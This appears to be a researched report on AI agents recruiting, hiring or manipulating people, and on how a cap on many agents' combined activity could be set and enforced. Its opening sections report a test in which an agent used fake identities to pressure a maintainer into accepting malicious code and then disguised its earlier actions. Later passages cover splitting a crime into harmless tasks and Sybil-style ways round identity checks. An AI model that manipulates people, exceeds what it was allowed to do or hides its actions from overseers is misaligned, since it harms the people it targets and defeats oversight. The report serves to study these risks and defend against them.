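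In July 2026, without being told to, a model chose to get people to act for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

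In the most serious run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It needed a human maintainer to approve the change, so it researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI thinks that several of the attempts came close to succeeding, and that people's vigilance stopped them rather than a reliable technical barrier.

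AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents misbehaved in runs without that mistake too. Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined that possibility by replaying the run in a simulation. The researchers edited the agent's summary of its own work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

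Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked when they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested. A company therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether it would manipulate people. The simulation measured only how often models tried to manipulate someone, not how often people gave in.

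### Services through which agents hire people

An agent with a budget may be able to hire people instead of tricking them. Agents that run shops have already hired staff, and a website called RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets agents post jobs, choose workers and pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people have signed up, by the platform's own count, and that contract and labour law were not written with such an arrangement in mind.

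*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs listed on the site one day that month. At least 99 came through channels meant for software, although people may have been behind some of those. The median pay was $25 per worker. At that rate, an agent with a daily budget of $100 could offer four jobs a day, and a thousand such agents could offer 4,000. Some of the jobs were plainly abusive, such as opening accounts under false pretences or impersonating someone. The paper has direct evidence that people used the site for fraud, but only suggestive evidence that agents used it in ways their owners had not approved.

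Offering a job is also much easier than getting it done. The 303 jobs had 12,049 places and attracted 50,953 applications, but the people or agents offering them seem to have filled only 295 places, about 2.4%. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing. Artificial Studio (2026) relays a report by the German newspaper *Die Zeit* that found no completed jobs and 400,000 fake profiles, so even the number of willing workers may be exaggerated. RentAHuman's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, does mention live projects, including a laundromat managed by an AI.

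Despite RentAHuman's problems, agents may still be able to hire people by other means. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an agent with a credit card and a login can use ordinary freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, where many people already do real work.

### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

Many experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers four of the most demanding, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for elite competitive debaters and 7 for professional fundraisers. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly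 as the debaters, its advantage disappeared. The AI seems to have persuaded people mainly by giving them more information, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

But an agent that needs a file or a signature has to get someone to act. In their last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to a children's charity. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The fundraisers had to make their case by text, which is probably not how they usually work.

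In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. Getting people to give money was harder, and in the first experiment people with bonuses of between 50 pence and £4 gave an average of only 8 pence more.

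| What researchers measured | People | Effect of talking to AI | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a policy | 2,782 | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Signing a petition (second experiment) | 9,950 | 19.7 percentage points | No follow-up |
| Donating from a £1 bonus | 2,888 | 21 pence | None detectable on a new donation after about 4.5 months |

An agent seeking lasting political influence would have to keep talking to people, because the effects of persuasion fade. That fading gives much less protection when the agent needs someone to act only once. For example, a software maintainer has to be persuaded to approve malicious code only once, and it doesn't matter if he regrets it a month later.

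In the petition study, the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. An agent looking for help may therefore do better to search for someone who already agrees with it than to convert an opponent, and a thousand instances can search through many people.

A British criminal case also involved someone who already had a plan. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told an AI companion that he intended to kill the Queen, and it encouraged him. Police later arrested him on royal grounds with a crossbow. Krook reports that the judge considered the chatbot's encouragement part of the reason for the crime. But Chail was mentally ill and the plan was his own, so the case is weak evidence that an agent could recruit an ordinary person to commit a crime.

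The actions in the experiments required very little effort or sacrifice. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donors gave up money they had only just received. Nobody risked a job or broke a law. The researchers also paid participants to have the conversations, whereas a busy employee can ignore a message. The results show that AI can get many people to do small, lawful favours, but we can't infer from them how many would hand over a password.

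### Giving each person a harmless part

A person who would refuse to join a crime may still do one piece of it without knowing. An agent could split a job among people much as the hackers in the espionage campaign split theirs among Claude agents. One worker might photograph the entrance to a warehouse, a second collect a parcel there, and a third drive it across town. Each would have done an ordinary errand, but together they would have helped to steal the parcel.

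Workers on RentAHuman would have had trouble noticing such a plan. They see the description of their own task but not its purpose. The site also labelled 300 of the 303 jobs as coming from a human, including all those posted through software channels.

The law normally excuses a person who carries out part of a crime without knowing it, and blames whoever used that person. Krook calls this the innocent agent principle and argues that it fails when an AI agent gave the orders, because the law doesn't treat the agent as a person or as capable of criminal intent. If the agent's user had asked only for something legal, there may be nobody to convict. Krook suggests making users and workers liable for risks that are common knowledge, even if they intended no harm. Workers would then have more reason to ask what a job was for, but courts might also punish people who had been fooled.

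People who do narrow tasks can also extend what a group of agents can do. Tomašev and colleagues note that a patchwork AGI might include people who supply skills the agents lack, such as handling physical objects. They accept that this could make the idea trivial, since people already have general ability. But they think it still applies in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals and coordinate the work, and people only carry out the pieces. A company that judged its agents' combined abilities by their permissions alone would miss what people could add. A search like Parisel's would have to include the people the agents can contact, which could be almost anyone if an agent has an email account.

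Monitoring would also be harder. A developer can try to examine everything one customer's agents do, but three workers hired through three websites leave no shared record.

### People as a brake

An agent that needs people to act for it gives them a chance to stop it. In the coup scenario, by contrast, AI replaces the people who might have refused. A clerk who gets a strange request can say no, mention it to a colleague or tell the police, and fear of prison may be part of the reason. Tips of this kind exposed many of the frauds in the ACFE survey.

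Suppose each person an agent approaches has a chance *p* of helping and a chance *r* of reporting it to somebody who can stop it, and everyone else ignores the request. If the agent approaches people one at a time, the chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is at most

*p* / (*p* + *r*)

Suppose each person an agent asks has a 1% chance of helping and a 5% chance of reporting the request. If the agent asks one person at a time and waits for each answer, its chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it is one in six, even if it can ask as many people as it likes. If it needs three helpers, the chance falls to about 1 in 216. But if a thousand instances each send one request at the same moment, about ten people will help and fifty will report it, and the reports may come too late.

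Large schemes are also harder to keep secret. If each member had a 5% chance of revealing a scheme within a year, a group of 10 would have a 60% chance of keeping it secret, and a group of 100 would have a 0.6% chance. The 5% is invented, and a real figure is hard to obtain because nobody can count the schemes that never came out.

This protection depends on how many people know there is something to reveal. If 100 workers each do a harmless part and only two understand the plan, the chance that it stays secret for a year is about 90%, compared with 0.6% if all 100 understand it. The threat of prosecution also weakens, because it can't deter people who don't know a crime is taking place. Even suspicious workers may go ahead. In 2023, the TaskRabbit worker asked whether the client was a robot, then accepted a false answer.

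### Testing requests that cost people something

Many companies already send their staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them. Researchers could run similar tests at companies whose staff had agreed to be tested occasionally without knowing when. An agent would ask employees to break a real rule in a way that was secretly harmless, such as sending it a confidential file that the researchers had made up. Employees would believe they were risking a reprimand or their job until the researchers explained the test.

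The researchers would decide at random whether the agent offered money, gave honest arguments, lied or openly asked a manager for permission. They would vary the payment from a few dollars to a week's wages and have human colleagues make some of the same requests for comparison. They would give some requests whole to one employee and split others into harmless-looking parts for several employees. They would record who helped, who refused, who reported the request and how quickly. Some tests should follow months of ordinary work with the agent, because the people in the persuasion experiments were talking to strangers.

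If hardly anyone helped an agent once their own job was at risk, and reports arrived within minutes, companies could reasonably count on their staff to limit what agents can do. If people helped agents about as often as they helped trusted colleagues, or if splitting the request eliminated most reports, restricting an agent's tools would achieve much less. Companies would also need to restrict whom an agent could contact and what it could offer them.

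## Whether a cap on the total can be set and enforced

A company can restrict whom each agent may contact and what it may offer, but a thousand agents can still make a thousand times as many offers as one. To enforce a cap on what they do together, somebody has to decide what to count, know which agents to count together, and be able to refuse further requests once the agents reach it.

### What to count

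| Cap on | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | How many copies run at once | How fast each copy works |
| Computing | The work of all copies, whatever their number | Better software, which gets more work from the same computing |
| Money | Joint spending | Favours, free services and theft |
| Credentials | How many accounts and keys the agents hold | How much a single key can open |
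| Links between agents | Who can contact whom | Messages left in shared files |

A cap on the number of instances is easy to understand, and it makes it possible in principle to work out where permissions can spread, but it doesn't limit how fast each instance works. A cap on computing limits both number and speed, but it loosens as software improves. At the rate of improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a fixed cap would allow four times as much work after one year and sixteen times as much after two, so somebody would have to keep lowering it to hold the total steady.

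Limiting the number of links works badly because a hierarchy needs few of them. A company that allowed its 10,000 agents 9,000 links could still have a connected group of 9,001. Limiting each group to 50 agents would work better, provided that the groups had no shared place to leave messages, such as the package store that OpenAI's agents used.

### A shared pool for 10,000 agents

If a company gives each of 10,000 instances $500, they can spend $5 million. If they all draw on one pool of $200,000 instead, they can't spend more than that, however many instances the company adds. (The company also has to decide whether the pool refills, since $200,000 a day is $73 million a year.)

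A $200,000 pool split equally among 10,000 agents gives each one $20. But 400 agents could spend $500 each, leaving nothing for the other 9,600. If the company pays whoever asks first, an agent has a reason to buy early and to buy more than it needs. The company could hold back part of the money for urgent purchases. It could also keep the $500 cap on each agent, so that one faulty agent could use up at most 0.25% of the pool.

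Simultaneous requests can push spending past the cap. Suppose the pool has $1,000 left and 100 agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees enough for a $500 purchase, and if they all buy, they spend $50,000. The payment system can prevent this by handling requests one at a time and deducting the money before it approves a purchase. A company with several payment systems could split the pool among them, for example into twenty parts of $10,000. The cap would then hold even if the systems lost contact with one another, but one part might run out while others still had money.

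To enforce the cap, the payment system only has to check the pool's balance, regardless of how many agents there are or whether they are copies. But the cap covers only money that comes from the pool.

### Caps on users, operators, developers and models

A $200,000 pool caps total spending by one company's agents, but not by all the agents that run on the same developer's model. If 10,000 companies use the developer's agents and each company sets a pool of that size, the agents can spend $2 billion in total. Company caps therefore have the same weakness as per-agent caps, because total spending can grow with the number of companies.

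A cap on each user would stop one person from running a huge number of agents through one service, but that person could open accounts with others. An operator, meaning the company that deploys the agents, can add up what its own agents do but not what a competitor's agents do. A developer can add up its customers' use, but customers can divide their work among several developers. A cap on one model stops working when customers move to the next version.

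The right scope for a cap depends on the danger. If the worry is a flaw in one model's weights, the cap should cover every copy of that model, whoever runs it. If the worry is one dishonest customer, it should cover everything that customer controls. Preventing gradual disempowerment would require a cap across a whole economy, which only governments could impose.

### Limits on identities that cost nothing

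Suppose an online service gives each new customer $5 of free computing. Somebody who opens 10,000 accounts gets $50,000 worth. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a version in which one attacker runs many agents whose identities are each valid, so checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

In 2002, John Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that a large system can't prevent this unless a trusted body vouches for identities or some very unrealistic conditions hold. Without such a body, a service might ask each applicant to prove that it has a computer of its own, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a basic machine one minute. Douceur worked out how an attacker could get past tests like this:

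- An attacker with as much computing power as 10,000 basic machines can pass as 10,000 applicants.
- If the service tests applicants one after another, a single basic machine can pass as any number of them, at a rate of 1,440 a day.
- If the service admits anyone whom three existing members vouch for, an attacker with three accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes.
- If 900 honest members test newcomers at different times and three vouchers are enough, one basic machine can get 300 identities by approaching a different trio each time.

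These results pose a bigger problem with agents than with people, because an operator that can run 10,000 agents already has the computing power to pass 10,000 tests. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) adds that methods for proving that someone is a unique human don't carry over to agents, which have no bodies and can be duplicated for almost nothing. It suggests looking for substitutes, such as model fingerprints, statements from operators or deposits of money, but treats the problem as unsolved. With a deposit of $100 per agent, 10,000 false identities would tie up $1 million, which a rich attacker could afford. The cost would be lower if one deposit or computer could serve several identities, a problem that *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines.

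A service can also give newcomers very little until they have earned trust. But *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this is inefficient, because limits meant for dishonest newcomers also hold back honest ones. False identities can also earn trust by praising one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example in which one agent registers many identities that vouch for each other, until it looks like a business with many satisfied customers.

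The alternative is to have a trusted body issue credentials. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each person at most one main credential and letting others see which agents belong to the same person. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that European governments issue tokens that people would use to vouch for software visiting a website. Each person would get a limited number of tokens per site and period, and the site would not learn who the person was. This would protect privacy but make it hard for websites to work out how many agents one person was running across all of them.

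### Whose agents they are, and which ones act as one

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. "Thin" identity links each AI action to a responsible person, much as banks have to identify their customers. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a consistent set of goals, whoever owns them.

They explain thick identity with twins called Anna and Betty. Suppose that whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. But if each twin is happy whenever either of them gets what she wants, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to treat them as one. A cap has to treat such agents as one too, because two agents that share a goal and have a $500 limit each can together put $1,000 toward it.

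A cap on what one owner's agents may do needs only thin identity, which links each agent to its owner. A cap on agents that pursue a common goal for different owners needs thick identity, which tracks each agent over time and distinguishes it from others by its goals. Thick identity is much harder to establish because agents may exist for only a few minutes, or have their model, instructions and memory replaced one by one. Two instances can also behave alike while pursuing different goals.

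Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid most of these difficulties with an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. Every action it takes would need a digital certificate, and a public registry would name its owners. An AI manager that shared control with an agent that had different goals would risk losing the company's money, so they expect each A-corp to end up run by AIs with shared goals. Nobody has tested this prediction about how markets would behave. The certificates and registry look more useful for a total cap, because a regulator could look up every A-corp that one person owned.

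The registry could also show what each agent may do, for example sign contracts of up to $10,000 until a certain date. A business would check the registry before dealing with the agent, and any deal beyond the agent's authority would fail the check. But to enforce a total, the registry would also need to record how much of its authority the agent had already used. Otherwise the agent could sign a $10,000 contract with each of a hundred businesses and pass every check.

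One owner might register thousands of A-corps to get thousands of limits. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each company costs money, but, as in Douceur's first result, richer owners can afford more of them. Counting all of one person's companies toward a single limit would be a better defence.

They don't expect enough people to register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its registration, and a money launderer would prefer not to check. They want the law to require agents to show credentials and businesses to check them.

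### Adding up accounts in commodity markets

Regulators and exchanges in American commodity markets already limit the total number of contracts one trader can hold, because a trader with too many contracts to buy wheat, for example, might be able to manipulate its price. People try to evade these limits by using several accounts. According to a notice on govinfo, the US government's document service, the rules have three parts: the limits, exemptions, and a method for deciding which accounts to add together.

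Under the current federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a trader has to count every account whose trading they control or in which they have a stake of at least 10%. The rules treat people who act together under an agreement, even an unspoken one, as one person. If the limit is 1,000 contracts and a trader holds 900 in each of fifty accounts, no single account is over the limit, but the trader's total of 45,000 is 44,000 over.

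Anyone who controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must also add up the positions in them, even if an exemption would otherwise apply. This rule is a promising model for copies of one AI system, but it applies to a person who controls several accounts, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a thousand unrelated customers who each let the same model trade for them.

If a company wants a business it partly owns to be counted separately, it has to show that the two are independent. They must not know each other's trading decisions or share the employees who make them, and they must have developed their trading systems separately. A senior officer has to certify this, and the regulator can demand evidence and withdraw the exemption. Two subsidiaries that traded with copies of one model would probably struggle to qualify. The rules are enforceable largely because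 traders have to use an exchange or a registered broker, both of which keep records, and because the company has to justify treating its accounts as separate.

### Split payments and privacy budgets

Banks in the United States have to report large cash transactions. If the threshold is $10,000, somebody with $45,000 could try to avoid a report by making five deposits of $9,000. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a federal law published on govinfo, makes it a crime to split transactions for this purpose, even across several banks. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in more serious cases. The law does not limit how much anyone may deposit. It works because banks keep records that show a suspicious pattern, and because people fear prison.

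But prosecutors have to prove that the person meant to avoid a report, which may be impossible if an agent split the payments without its owner's knowledge. A rule for agents would therefore work better if it added up the payments whatever the reason for splitting them.

Privacy researchers have a way to add up much smaller things. With differential privacy, whoever keeps a database adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer reveals little about any one person. A number called ε measures how much it can reveal. Including or removing one person's record can change the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.72. If the keeper gives several answers, the factor for all of them together is at most

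*e*^(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₖ*)

so the keeper can simply add up the values of ε. With a budget of 1 and questions that use 0.1 each, the keeper stops after ten answers. An agent that tried to work out a colleague's salary by comparing two averages would then get only a rough estimate.

If the budget belongs to the database, it makes no difference whether one agent asks ten questions or ten agents ask one each, and an agent gains nothing by using false identities. If each agent had its own budget of ten questions, a thousand agents working together could ask 10,000 and average away most of the noise. A budget for the whole database fails only if agents can get answers without going through the keeper, for instance from a copy of the data. As with the company's pool of money, the disadvantage is that the first few agents can use up the budget and leave nothing for the rest.

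A cap on the total is therefore easiest to enforce when everyone has to get a resource through a single access point that measures use. Without one, somebody has to work out which agents to count together.

### Rules for markets of agents

Tomašev and colleagues want to create such gates by having agents trade in an enclosed market with controlled connections to the internet and the banking system. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and so would any agents it created. Agents would pay a fee for each interaction. At one cent per message, a normal negotiation of fifty messages would cost 50 cents, while ten million spam messages would cost $100,000. Agents doing risky work would also put down a deposit, which they would lose if they caused harm through malice or negligence.

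Besides fixed limits, the market would have automatic "circuit breakers" triggered by warning signs, such as one group taking too much of the computing power or an agent creating others unusually fast. These could slow the group down, cut it off or give it a strict quota. In an emergency, they could pause nearly all the market's activity. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest taxing or inspecting any owner or group that gains too much power.

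Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn any fixed threshold and stay just below it, so they propose keeping some thresholds secret and changing them. Secret, changing thresholds might work better against agents, but honest companies would find it harder to plan around a limit they couldn't see, or to challenge one they thought unfair. The researchers also accept that every useful connection to the outside world is a possible leak, and that agents might overwhelm the people who check what passes through. Most of their proposals still need to be developed and tested.

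Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, suggests dividing power among agents as constitutions divide it among branches of government. Some agents would write the rules for a task, others would carry it out, and others would check the result before anything irreversible happened. In an international payment, for example, the agents that sent the money could not change the limit on the amount or approve their own work. Separating duties does not by itself cap the agents' total power. Ruan also proposes deposits that rule-breakers lose and a tax that rises as an agent's market share grows. The tax would make growth more expensive, but it would not stop an agent that earned enough to pay it.

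Disputes in Ruan's system would go to a court run partly through software. If agents could vote in such a court, one operator could create 10,000 voters. *Toward Web 4.0* points out that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. Ruan illustrates the design with an imagined case rather than a working test, and belongs to the foundation behind the blockchain and digital token that the system would use.

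### Limits on totals in 2026

Developers already set some total caps, mainly to share out scarce computing and control bills. OpenAI and Anthropic apply rate limits and monthly spending limits to a customer's whole organisation, so starting more agents doesn't give the customer more computing per minute, though the limits rise for customers who spend more. Some products also limit the size of a group of agents. Arbel and colleagues mention the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a task, but that doesn't limit how many tasks a customer starts.

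Governments' clearest caps on a total are in older laws that weren't written for AI agents but cover them. A firm with a thousand trading agents has to add up their positions because it controls all the accounts. Laws written for AI tend to focus on the model or its developer. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes their control. Arbel and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify how to assign responsibility when a system consists of millions of instances.

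### Arguments against total caps

There is no agreed measure of power. Mona, the agent that ran the Stockholm café, could spend $100 on napkins or on a message that persuaded a maintainer to accept malicious code, and either would count as $100 under a spending cap. Supporters of caps can reply that commodity rules don't measure power either. They count contracts in one commodity at a time, because too many can cause a known kind of harm. Several narrow caps could work the same way, but they would miss any route to power that nobody had thought to count.

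A cap is harder to enforce on downloadable models, because once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run copies without reporting it. Users have already removed most of the safeguards from one of OpenAI's published models. Arbel and colleagues answer that weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and compare them to DNA in a test tube. If sellers of computing had to check credentials, unregistered copies would have trouble buying it. This could limit large groups of agents, which need a lot of computing. It would do much less to limit small groups, people who own their hardware, or agents that steal computing.

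Companies and countries outside the cap might also gain an advantage. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may choose a less careful rival. A cap that covers everyone in a market avoids this, just as a tax on every automated task would change every firm's incentives at once. Arbel and colleagues think a large country could impose its rules on foreign agents by requiring them to register before they can access its market and computing. Foreign companies would then have a reason to comply when they sell there, but not when they do business elsewhere.

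A cap can also stop useful work. A retailer's agents might exhaust their pool in the busiest week of the year. Commodity rules address this problem by exempting companies that need large positions to protect their business against price changes. A company normally applies in advance, but if its needs suddenly increase, it can apply up to five business days after going over the limit. If the regulator refuses, the company must reduce its position within a reasonable time. Five days would be far too long for agents as fast as those that attacked Hugging Face. Exemptions could also pile up as permissions do. Commodity exchanges guard against this by requiring traders to reapply for the exchange's own exemptions at least once a year.

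The most serious objection to a cap is that whoever sets it could abuse that power. A body that could pause every agent in an economy could favour its friends or shut down its critics' businesses. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or even the agents themselves, might capture the central system and use it as a weapon. A developer that enforced the cap would have some of this power over all its customers.

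It would help to split the power to change a cap among several independent bodies. Any one of them might be able to lower it for a few days, while raising it would need the agreement of all of them. That would make it hard to remove the limit secretly, but one body could still harm a business by repeatedly lowering its cap, so courts would have to be able to review such decisions quickly. Capping what passes through a gate also gives the authorities less power than counting agents does, because the gatekeeper doesn't need to know who everyone is or what they are doing.

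### A trial that tries to break the cap

A useful trial would involve several operators and at least two developers, because a cap within one company would leave most of the hard problems untested. The agents would do real work for several months, including a busy season, under a joint limit on spending and computing. For comparison, other groups would do similar work with only per-agent caps.

Skilled testers would try to exceed the limit by creating thousands of identities, sending requests at the same moment, restoring old copies of agents, running downloaded models on rented computers and asking people to pay for things. The organisers would check the results against records from banks and computing providers, since agents might alter their own logs.

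The trial would have to show that the total stayed within the cap, or how far it went over and how quickly the system stopped it. It would also have to show how much useful work the cap prevented and how often the system counted unrelated companies as one. If the cap held for money from a shared account but failed whenever testers used new identities, governments would do better to cap accounts, data centres and other points of access than to count agents. The organisers should also record every request to raise the cap, who approved it and whether the cap later came down.
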